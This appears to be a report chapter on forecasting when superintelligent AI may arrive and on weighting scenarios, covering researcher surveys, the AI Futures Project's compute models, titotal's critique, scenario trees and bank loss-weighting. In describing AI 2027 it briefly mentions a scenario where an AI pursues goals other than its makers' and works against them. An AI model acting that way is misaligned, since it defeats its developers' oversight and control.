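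To get an overall probability from a conditional forecast, a planner has to include the other cases and weight each case by its likelihood. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 if nobody slows development and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. An official deciding how many staff to have ready by 2030 needs this overall figure, while one deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs to compare the two conditional figures to see how much it would reduce the chance of arrival by then.

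### From survey answers to a curve

Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and others gave the chance that it would arrive within set numbers of years.

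Each respondent supplies only three points. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. A computer fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail, as closely as possible to these points. Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If three researchers' curves show 20%, 40% and 90% by 2050, the combined forecast for 2050 is 50%.

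Fitting these curves adds further assumptions. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it assigns no probability to the event never happening. Its probabilities for distant dates also depend more on the curve's assumed shape than on what the researcher said.

The latest published results come from answers collected in autumn 2023. The combined forecast was that, if science continued without disruption, unaided machines would have a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents.

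Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116. This is inconsistent with the forecast for tasks, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. The 50% date for occupations should therefore be no later than the 2047 date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps the word "automation" made respondents think of firms actually replacing their staff, although the survey's instructions were to consider only whether it was feasible.

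Asking for a year instead of a probability has a smaller effect on the result. People who estimate the chance of arrival within a set period tend to imply later dates than people who name the year by which arrival reaches a set probability. Someone who names 2045 as the 50% year might have said 30% if asked for the chance of arrival by 2045.

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the combined forecast five times as much as a year of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which moved the forecast for all tasks by 13 years. Planners should therefore be wary of treating 2047 as the profession's view, especially since the answers are now three years old.

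### An expert panel and a public website

More recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

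The 2050 date leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel doesn't agree by 2100. Multiplying the experts' other answers by 80% accounts for those cases.

| Date | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early by the experts' own figures. The early dates change less, and for a planner worried about early arrival, the chance by 2039 is still 20%.

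Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one, and people can revise their forecasts at any time. In July 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed a date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800.

The date for the stronger milestone has changed a lot. Hadshar records that it was 2040 on 31 October 2022, after falling by about 15 years within months as a series of impressive models appeared. The date for the weaker milestone was 2028 then and still is. The details of the questions may explain this. The weaker one requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including learning the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and developers have little reason to attempt the full set. The stronger one includes assembling a model car, so slow progress in robotics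 could delay it even if AI could already do every office job.

### From a trend to thousands of simulated futures

Forecasters can use a model to split the question of when AI will arrive into several narrower ones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Her median arrival date was 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

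The AI Futures Project's current model, first released in December 2025, starts from effective compute. This measures the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm gets the same ability from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The model then works as follows:

1. It projects the growth of computing power, research staff and software quality.
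2. It sets a threshold, the amount of effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder.
3. It lets AI speed up research before and after that point. Better AI writes more of the code, which improves the software, which raises effective compute and produces better AI. Later stages also depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different inputs, drawn at random from the ranges that a forecaster considers plausible.

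The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given year is the proportion of runs in which it does. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs produce an automated coder by 2029, the probability is 30%.

The third step has a large effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*, mainly because it represents automated research differently. In August 2026 the group updated the model to include the time needed to train a new system before software improvements can take effect, which lowered the modelled probability of very fast progress after the automated coder arrives.

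The fourth step is why one run with median inputs can give a different date from the median of all the runs. Suppose progress needs two stages, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median inputs takes four. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven. Five of the nine include a six-year stage, so they take at least seven years.

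A run with median inputs can also give a later date than the median of all the runs. If the two stages were alternative routes to the same milestone, AI would arrive when the faster one succeeded. The run with median inputs would still take two years, but in five of the nine combinations at least one route takes only a year, so the median would be one year. A single run can show a typical story, but a planner who wants the date by which AI has even odds of arriving needs the full set of runs.

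### titotal's criticism

Drawing inputs at random does not correct a wrong formula. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model behind *AI 2027*. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters had to choose how fast the horizon would grow and how long it would need to be for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

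Each of them gave about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve, on which every doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the next took about 4 months and the one after that about 3.6. titotal pointed out what happens if this continues:

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

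On this curve, an infinite number of doublings fits into 45 months, so AI can do tasks of any length within four years, regardless of its starting ability or the threshold. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although its median was 2035. titotal also objected that every run used the same 10% figure, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

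Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors, withdrew one of their arguments for the faster curve, and admitted that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent a typical run. Lifland agreed that the exact formula was fairly arbitrary but defended the general idea. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought a forecast should include the forecaster's best guesses for important factors that nobody has yet measured. A revised model, which let the 10% figure vary, had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of the superhuman coder and still gave a 25–40% chance of its arrival by the end of 2027.

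One commenter objected that forecasters who choose a formula that is sensitive to its inputs, then pick inputs that feel right, might as well draw the graph by hand. Another thought the model was only a check that the authors' wider view did not conflict with known trends. The second reading seems closer to how the authors formed their opinions, but many readers of *AI 2027* would have taken the graphs as the source of the forecast.

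The criticism contributed to a later forecast. In July 2025, Lifland's median for AGI shifted to a later date, and the AI Futures Project lists corrections to the model among the reasons. A large share of the runs would have given an early date whatever METR had measured as the current horizon, so those runs reflected the formula more than evidence about AI. However, titotal did not show that early arrival was unlikely.

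### Three ways to set the threshold

By August 2026 the group itself was describing "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. People disagreed strongly about whether growth would be faster than exponential, and nobody knew which horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added coding uplift and company revenue as other ways to set the threshold.

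Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity that doubles therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

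$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| An uplift of 32 is needed, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |

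The threshold is the hardest input to observe, but raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast arrival by less than four months. Current uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4 in an internal survey. METR's experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The estimate of the doubling time also relies largely on staff surveys. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than those surveys implied, partly because he trusts colleagues who think growth is slower.

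The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The method extends this relationship and uses a guess of how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

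Each author mixes the results of the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that all three produced nearly the same date for him, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share the rest of the model. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its authors may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling his inputs.

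### Adjusting the model by judgement

The three authors adjust the model's output before publishing their final forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to reflect how closely events were following *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar correction in 2025, when he moved the model's December 2028 date for a superhuman coder to 2030, and he now thinks the later date is more accurate. For the steps after coding, he expects faster progress than the model projects, because it omits AI's effect on chip design and production. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

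After these changes, the three forecasts for an automated coder in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10% dates fall within five months of one another, while their 90% dates are up to forty years apart. Part of this spread is common to all such models because, as the AI Futures Project notes, growth in computing power and staff will be slower in later years, so a forecaster who expects a longer wait should also be less certain when it will end. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 in April.

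Lifland and colleagues revised these forecasts less than three months later, after METR's November report. They kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they inferred from the report. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because the runs that met both conditions usually had slower growth.

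Filtering is a sound way to update a model if its range of futures includes something close to the truth. The August model gave such a speed-up a very low probability, so the new date depends on an extreme part of that model, where a small error in the assumptions could change the date a great deal. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one based on staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their final forecast is a judgement based on all the results. They describe their search for what went wrong in the August model as highly preliminary.

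### Combining forecasters who disagree

A planner may want to combine several distributions into one. The easiest method is to average their medians, but this can produce a date that none of the forecasters expects. For example, if Ana expects superintelligence very soon and Ben expects it in the 2040s, the average falls in between, on a date neither of them expects.

| Arrival | Ana | Ben | Equal mixture |
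|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 80% | 4% | 42% |
| 2030–2035 | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| 2036–2040 | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| 2041–2050 | 2% | 48% | 25% |
| Later, or never | 0% | 26% | 13% |

Ana's median is late 2028 and Ben's is around the start of 2046, so the average of their medians is 2037. But Ana gives only a 4% chance of arrival from 2036 to 2040, and Ben gives 12%. Two people who agreed on a median of 2037 would produce the same average.

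The last column instead averages the probabilities for each period, which keeps the disagreement visible as one cluster before 2030 and another in the 2040s. A planner who mostly fears being late, and so aims for the 10% point, would want to be ready in 2027, but might start ten years too late after hearing only "2037". Publishing only the median of the averaged distribution, about the end of 2033, would be nearly as misleading.

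Averaging real forecasters' medians may lose information only about the tail. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for the arrival of an automated coder average to December 2028, and an equal mixture of their distributions has almost the same median. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would not arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave about 50%. The mixture gives about 30%, which can't be worked out from the average date.

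Mixing suits cases where one forecaster may be right and the other wrong. If two people use the same evidence and method and differ only through small errors, it makes more sense to average their 10% dates, their 50% dates and so on. For Ana and Ben, averaging would give a single broad hump around 2037, which poorly describes their disagreement about how AI works.

Some forecasters combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. If one person gives a 1% chance of arrival within two years and another gives 50%, the plain average is 25.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 10, or 9%. This method gives more influence to people who are very sure, which is sensible only if their confidence is justified. A planner who acts when the risk reaches 10% would prepare if they used the plain average, but not if they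 used the geometric mean of the odds.

Published forecasts differ in how much disagreement they preserve. Grace and colleagues average whole probability curves, so pessimists and optimists both affect the result. Sentinel's "median of medians" leaves out each person's uncertainty, though the team also gives a range. The AI Futures Project shows its three authors' distributions separately, so a planner who trusts Lifland twice as much as Kokotajlo can give Lifland's distribution twice the weight.

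## How are scenarios constructed and given probabilities?

A distribution of arrival dates gives the probability of superintelligence by 2030, but doesn't describe how it would come about. One company might automate its research and reach superintelligence within months, or many companies might get there gradually over a decade. A government would need to prepare differently for each, even if both ended in the same year. Scenarios can describe these differences, but planners can weight them by probability only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover the possible futures, and most scenario writers have had other aims.

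### Scenarios that were never meant to have odds

Scenario planning began as a way to think about nuclear war, which no general had ever fought. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, 2020) traces it to Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, who wanted to use invented case histories to make up for this lack of experience. Businesses later made the method more systematic. Planners choose two important uncertainties, take the extreme values of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. They then work backwards from each ending to explain how it came about.

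A RAND report on China's strategy described four scenarios for China in about thirty years' time: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock place these roughly on a grid whose axes are the strength of China's political leadership and the strength of its economy. Such scenarios are meant to challenge people's assumptions, and many scenario planners refuse to attach probabilities to them. Scoblic and Tetlock object that an official who learns only that China might rise, fall or do anything in between has little to act on.

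Before assigning probabilities to a grid like this, a planner has to divide each axis at a definite point, such as average growth of 3%. If the corners describe only extremes, a moderately successful China fits none of them, and the four probabilities add up to less than 100%.

The two axes also tend to be correlated. Suppose strong leadership and a strong economy each have a 50% chance. If they were unrelated, each of the four scenarios would have a 25% chance. But if strong leadership is 80% likely with a strong economy and only 20% likely with a weak one, the scenarios where both are strong or both are weak have a 40% chance each, and the two mixed scenarios have a 10% chance each.

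### Why a detailed story is improbable

Suppose a story about AI has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With ten such steps it falls to 11%. Every step seems likely, but the story as a whole probably won't happen.

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but readers often feel that it does because detail makes a story easier to believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, at a 1982 conference, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's estimates were about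 three times as high on average, even though every future with both events includes a suspension. As a current example, Scoblic and Tetlock say people may think that a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to picture either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then gave a higher probability to the victory they had pictured. Scoblic and Tetlock add that people who have imagined a scenario become quicker to see evidence that it is coming true, a problem US intelligence agencies have struggled with for decades.

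Some readers of a single vivid story about superintelligence may overestimate its probability, while others may notice an implausible detail and dismiss the whole danger. To avoid both errors, a forecaster can assign the probability to a broad class of futures, such as "AI automates AI research by 2030 and superintelligence follows within two years", and present the story as one example from that class.

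### How Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025. They then scrapped the full draft and wrote the scenario again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as whether the AI would have the goals its makers intended and how far the government would get involved. They then had to fill in many details that they knew were unlikely. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and put the most likely one in the story, though Lifland recalled that they gave it only about a 10% or 20% chance.

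A story cannot be more likely than its least likely part, so that one detail limits the probability of the whole *AI 2027* scenario to about 20%, even before considering its dates. The speed of events in 2027 was also a rough guess. The team thought progress from AI that could mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that outperforms all humans at everything might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

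A different problem is that choosing the likeliest option every time produces a story with too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a shocking event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include one, yet over two years there is about a 52% chance of at least one. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises, although each extra one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

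The two endings share the same events until a committee sees warning signs that the AI is working against its makers and votes on whether to slow down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have described a full range of futures, but it had to settle for two. The endings are not a set of weighted scenarios, because neither covers a world in which AI progress stalls or superintelligence arrives in 2040.

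While writing the hopeful ending, the team tried a version in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they could not find realistic international politics that would allow the delay. This is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, though the team may have failed to think of a way.

The difference between a story and its class also affects how people should react when a prediction fails. In the story, China's government begins to nationalise the country's AI research in mid-2026. If that does not happen, the story as written is wrong, but the chance of very fast progress from automated research to superintelligence may hardly change.

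### Building a tree

Forecasters can build a set of weighted scenarios as a tree that branches at each important question:

1. Choose questions whose answers would change the decision. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, designed its scenarios for advanced AI around what policymakers would find most relevant. If an answer would not alter anyone's plans, it belongs in the story and not in the tree.
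2. Define the possible answers so that exactly one of them will turn out to be true.
3. Ask forecasters for the probability of each answer, assuming that everything earlier on that path has happened.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
5. Check that the results add up to 100% and agree with what the same forecasters say when asked directly.
6. Give each path its dates, a story and some early indicators.

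Suppose a panel gives a 40% chance that AI will be doing all AI research without human help by the end of 2030. If that happens, the panel gives even odds that superintelligence will follow within two years. If it doesn't, the panel gives even odds that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2050. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Scenario | Calculation | Weight | Superintelligence arrives |
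|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% | Within two years of automated research |
| Slow | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% | More than two years after automated research, or never |
| Late | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% | 2031–2050 |
| Not by 2050 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% | After 2050, or never |

The tree's weights add up to 100%, but they don't give the chance of superintelligence by 2050, because some slow futures reach it by then and others don't. The chance is between 50%, if none of them do, and 70%, if all of them do. The panel could get a single figure by also estimating the share of slow futures that reach superintelligence by 2050. If that share were 80%, the total would be 66%.

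The gap also shows why the direct check is useful. If the same panel had earlier given superintelligence a 35% chance of arriving by 2050, it would have contradicted its own tree, which implies at least 50%. The panel would then need to work out which of its answers it no longer believed.

When forecasters disagree, the panel should calculate each person's final scenario weights before averaging them. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to automated research by 2030 and 80% to fast progress afterwards, while another gives 20% to each. Their weights for the fast scenario are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging their answers before multiplying gives 50% and 50%, and a weight of only 25%. This second method loses the link between the two answers, since the forecaster who expects automation soon also expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence. It is better to average whole distributions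 of dates than medians for the same reason.

A planner can use early indicators to update the weights before any scenario has played out. Suppose one indicator is that AI chooses most of the research experiments at a leading company by the end of 2028. The panel estimates how likely this would be in each scenario and multiplies each estimate by the scenario's weight. The four results add up to 33%, which is the indicator's overall probability. If the indicator occurs, the planner divides each result by this sum to get that scenario's new weight.

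| Scenario | Weight now | Chance of the indicator | Weight if it appears | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 70% | 42% | 9% |
| Slow | 20% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Late | 30% | 20% | 18% | 36% |
| Not by 2050 | 30% | 10% | 9% | 40% |

If the indicator appears, the chance of automated research by 2030 rises from 40% to about 73%. The panel should record its estimates in advance, because people will be tempted afterwards to claim that their favourite scenario predicted whatever happened.

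### When the questions affect one another

A tree requires its questions to be in order, but some questions have no natural order. For example, a serious AI accident could lead governments to sign a treaty, but a treaty could also prevent an accident. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s for such cases. Forecasters give each event an initial probability and then estimate how much it would raise or lower the probability of every other event. A computer picks an event at random, simulates whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, and repeats until it has settled them all. After thousands of runs, the weight of each combination of events is the share of runs that ended in it.

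The work grows quickly as events are added. Ten events require 90 judgements about how one event affects another and produce 1,024 possible combinations, which someone must then group into a handful of scenarios.

Forecasters can also misunderstand what the judgements mean. Suppose an accident has a 40% chance, a treaty has a 30% chance, and an accident would raise the chance of a treaty to 60%. Both then happen in 24% of futures, so 80% of the futures with a treaty also have an accident. The 80% includes accidents that led to a treaty, so it can be correct even if a treaty makes later accidents less likely. A forecaster who considers only that later effect might object that 80% is too high. If some entries describe what an event would cause and others describe how often two events occur together, the computer will produce precise but meaningless weights.

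### Three points on a curve

When the main uncertainty is a single quantity, such as the cost of a safety programme, planners can take three scenarios from its distribution. A common rule in decision analysis uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. The weighted average of the three values is close to the true mean for many ordinary distributions, and for a bell curve the rule reproduces the spread almost exactly.

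Each of the three values stands for a range of outcomes. If the rule gives a weight of 18.5% to an early-arrival scenario set in 2028, the chance of arrival by 2028 is 5%, because the scenario also represents somewhat later dates. A minister who saw the label "2028: 18.5%" would probably misread it as the chance of arrival by 2028.

Long tails cause more serious trouble. Suppose a forecaster's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the wait until superintelligence are 1, 12 and 140 years. The rule gives an average wait of

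$$0.185 \times 1 + 0.63 \times 12 + 0.185 \times 140 \approx 34 \text{ years}$$

More than three-quarters of this average comes from the 140-year figure. Changing that figure to 250 years would add about 20 years to the average, and nobody has evidence to show which of the two is more accurate. A forecaster who gives "never" more than a 5% chance has no 95th percentile. For arrival dates, a separate branch for "later, or never", as in the tree, is therefore safer.

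### Finding the indicators worth watching

An indicator is useful only if it has a reasonable chance of appearing and would change people's minds if it did. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such indicators. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability substantially, and gave a new estimate assuming each event occurred.

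The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their view of extinction would change depending on whether it happened. From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief.

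If someone puts the risk of extinction at 5%, an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 50% would change it by 0.09 percentage points on average. An event that has a 20% chance and would raise the estimate to only 10% would change it by 2 points on average, counting the fall to 3.75% if the event doesn't happen. By this simple measure, the less dramatic event is about 22 times as informative.

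McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, but they expected the answer to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction.

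The study sampled only eight people and included judgements made in under a minute. The forecasters also had to predict how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the first questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the indicators and the risk of extinction given each one.

The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk, tended to learn most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, most of whom were very worried, gave more weight to what AI can do and whether developers have made it safe. If this difference is real, a government that wants broad agreement on when to act needs indicators of both kinds, because a sign that alarms the worried experts might not persuade the sceptics.

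Conditional trees usually follow a single path of increasing danger. They leave out many other futures, so they can't supply a full set of probabilities. But they can suggest indicators for each branch of a tree that includes a full set.

### Clusters of questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose that analysts write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would point towards one scenario or another. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on political events three to five years away, so asking them directly for the probability of "triumphant China" in 2050 would be of little use. For that scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock's example questions include whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023.

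Each question must be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test. A cluster of questions should also cover different subjects, because any single sign may turn out to be unimportant. If forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy gets a warning before anything happens. If forecasts across the whole cluster move in the same direction, the government has reason to reconsider its strategy.

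Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate their argument with examples but do not test it, and one of the examples shows a weakness. China's official growth rate in 2023 was about 5%. Few people had expected more than 10%, so learning that growth was below that level gave little evidence about which scenario for China was unfolding. Calculating the question's value of information in advance would have revealed this problem.

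A cluster of questions about AI would need similar care. Three questions about one company's benchmark scores would probably all move together, so a planner who treated them as separate evidence would shift the weights too far. A better cluster would combine a question about one benchmark with, for example, one about revenue and another about how much research AI does without supervision.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

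The most detailed published weights for AI scenarios come from a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to divide 100% among three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

- Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
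- Under moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Under rapid progress, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can shorten years of research to months or days.

AI had to match human cost and reliability, but it did not need to be in wide use.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
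| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The averages hide wide disagreement within each group. Among the AI experts, the middle half gave slow progress anything from 16.5% to 60%.

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's weights added up to 100% and that their forecasts for the scenarios were consistent with their overall forecast. For example, someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios cannot consistently expect 5% overall. The researchers asked people whose answers failed these checks to reconsider.

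The Forecasting Research Institute had used similar scenarios in its 2025 expert panel, where the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". These are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, objected that respondents could not choose anything slower than the slow scenario, which already assumes a great deal of progress, including robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the *best match*, so "slow" also covers futures with less progress than it describes.

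That reply makes the categories exhaustive but leaves the slowest and fastest ones very broad. A planner who sees 45% for slow progress cannot tell how much of that is for a near standstill. "Rapid" includes both the AI described in the survey and anything more capable, so the 14% that economists gave it is not their probability of superintelligence by 2030. A government preparing for superintelligence would have to divide the rapid scenario further.

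Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how soon they expected it to arrive. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% overall, but the typical range of uncertainty ran from 1% to 7%. A planner therefore needs a range of consequences for each scenario as well as its probability.

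### How banks weight their scenarios

Many banks already have to use weighted scenarios in their accounts. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 makes lenders estimate losses on their loans before borrowers default. The IFRS Foundation, whose board sets the standard, requires the estimate to be "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount" based on a range of possible outcomes. The standard does not prescribe a method, according to IFRScommunity's *IFRS 9 Impairment*. Banks typically use an upside, a base-case and a downside scenario, according to the consultancy Zanders, which compared Dutch banks' annual reports.

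Suppose a bank expects to lose €60 million in a boom, €100 million in its base case and €250 million in a recession, and gives these weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. Its expected loss is

$$0.2 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 250 = 137$$

or €137 million. A bank that planned only for the base case would set aside €37 million too little, because a recession adds far more to its losses than a boom takes away.

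Banks set the weights partly by judgement and can revise them as the outlook changes. Deloitte's *All clear to hold on tight* reports that by the end of 2025 lenders had moved weight towards their base and downside scenarios. Zanders measures caution by subtracting the upside weight from the downside weight, which gives 10 percentage points in the example. Moving another five points from the boom to the recession would add €9.5 million to the expected loss. Other banks keep the weights fixed and rewrite the scenarios. For several years, for example, Lloyds Banking Group has given 30% each to its upside, base and downside scenarios and 10% to a severe downside.

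A scenario's probability depends on how the scenario is defined. A mild recession is more likely than a depression, so two banks may agree about the economy but give their downside scenarios different weights. Similarly, two AI forecasters who both give 20% to "fast progress" may disagree about AI if they define that phrase differently.

Banks can base their scenario weights on long records of recessions and defaults, and auditors can challenge those weights. Forecasters of superintelligence have neither such records nor such auditors, so the banks' example does not show that AI scenarios can have accurate weights. The requirement that weights be unbiased is still useful for AI. A forecaster who wants governments to prepare may be tempted to raise the probability of the fast scenario from 20% to 40% as a precaution. But planners already account for the danger by assigning a very large loss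 to a catastrophe, so raising the probability as well would make them count the danger twice.

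## Are the probabilities good enough to plan by?

Some critics conclude that governments should not rely on the probabilities given by forecasters of superintelligence, because these forecasters have no record like the banks'. This argument became much more public in 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

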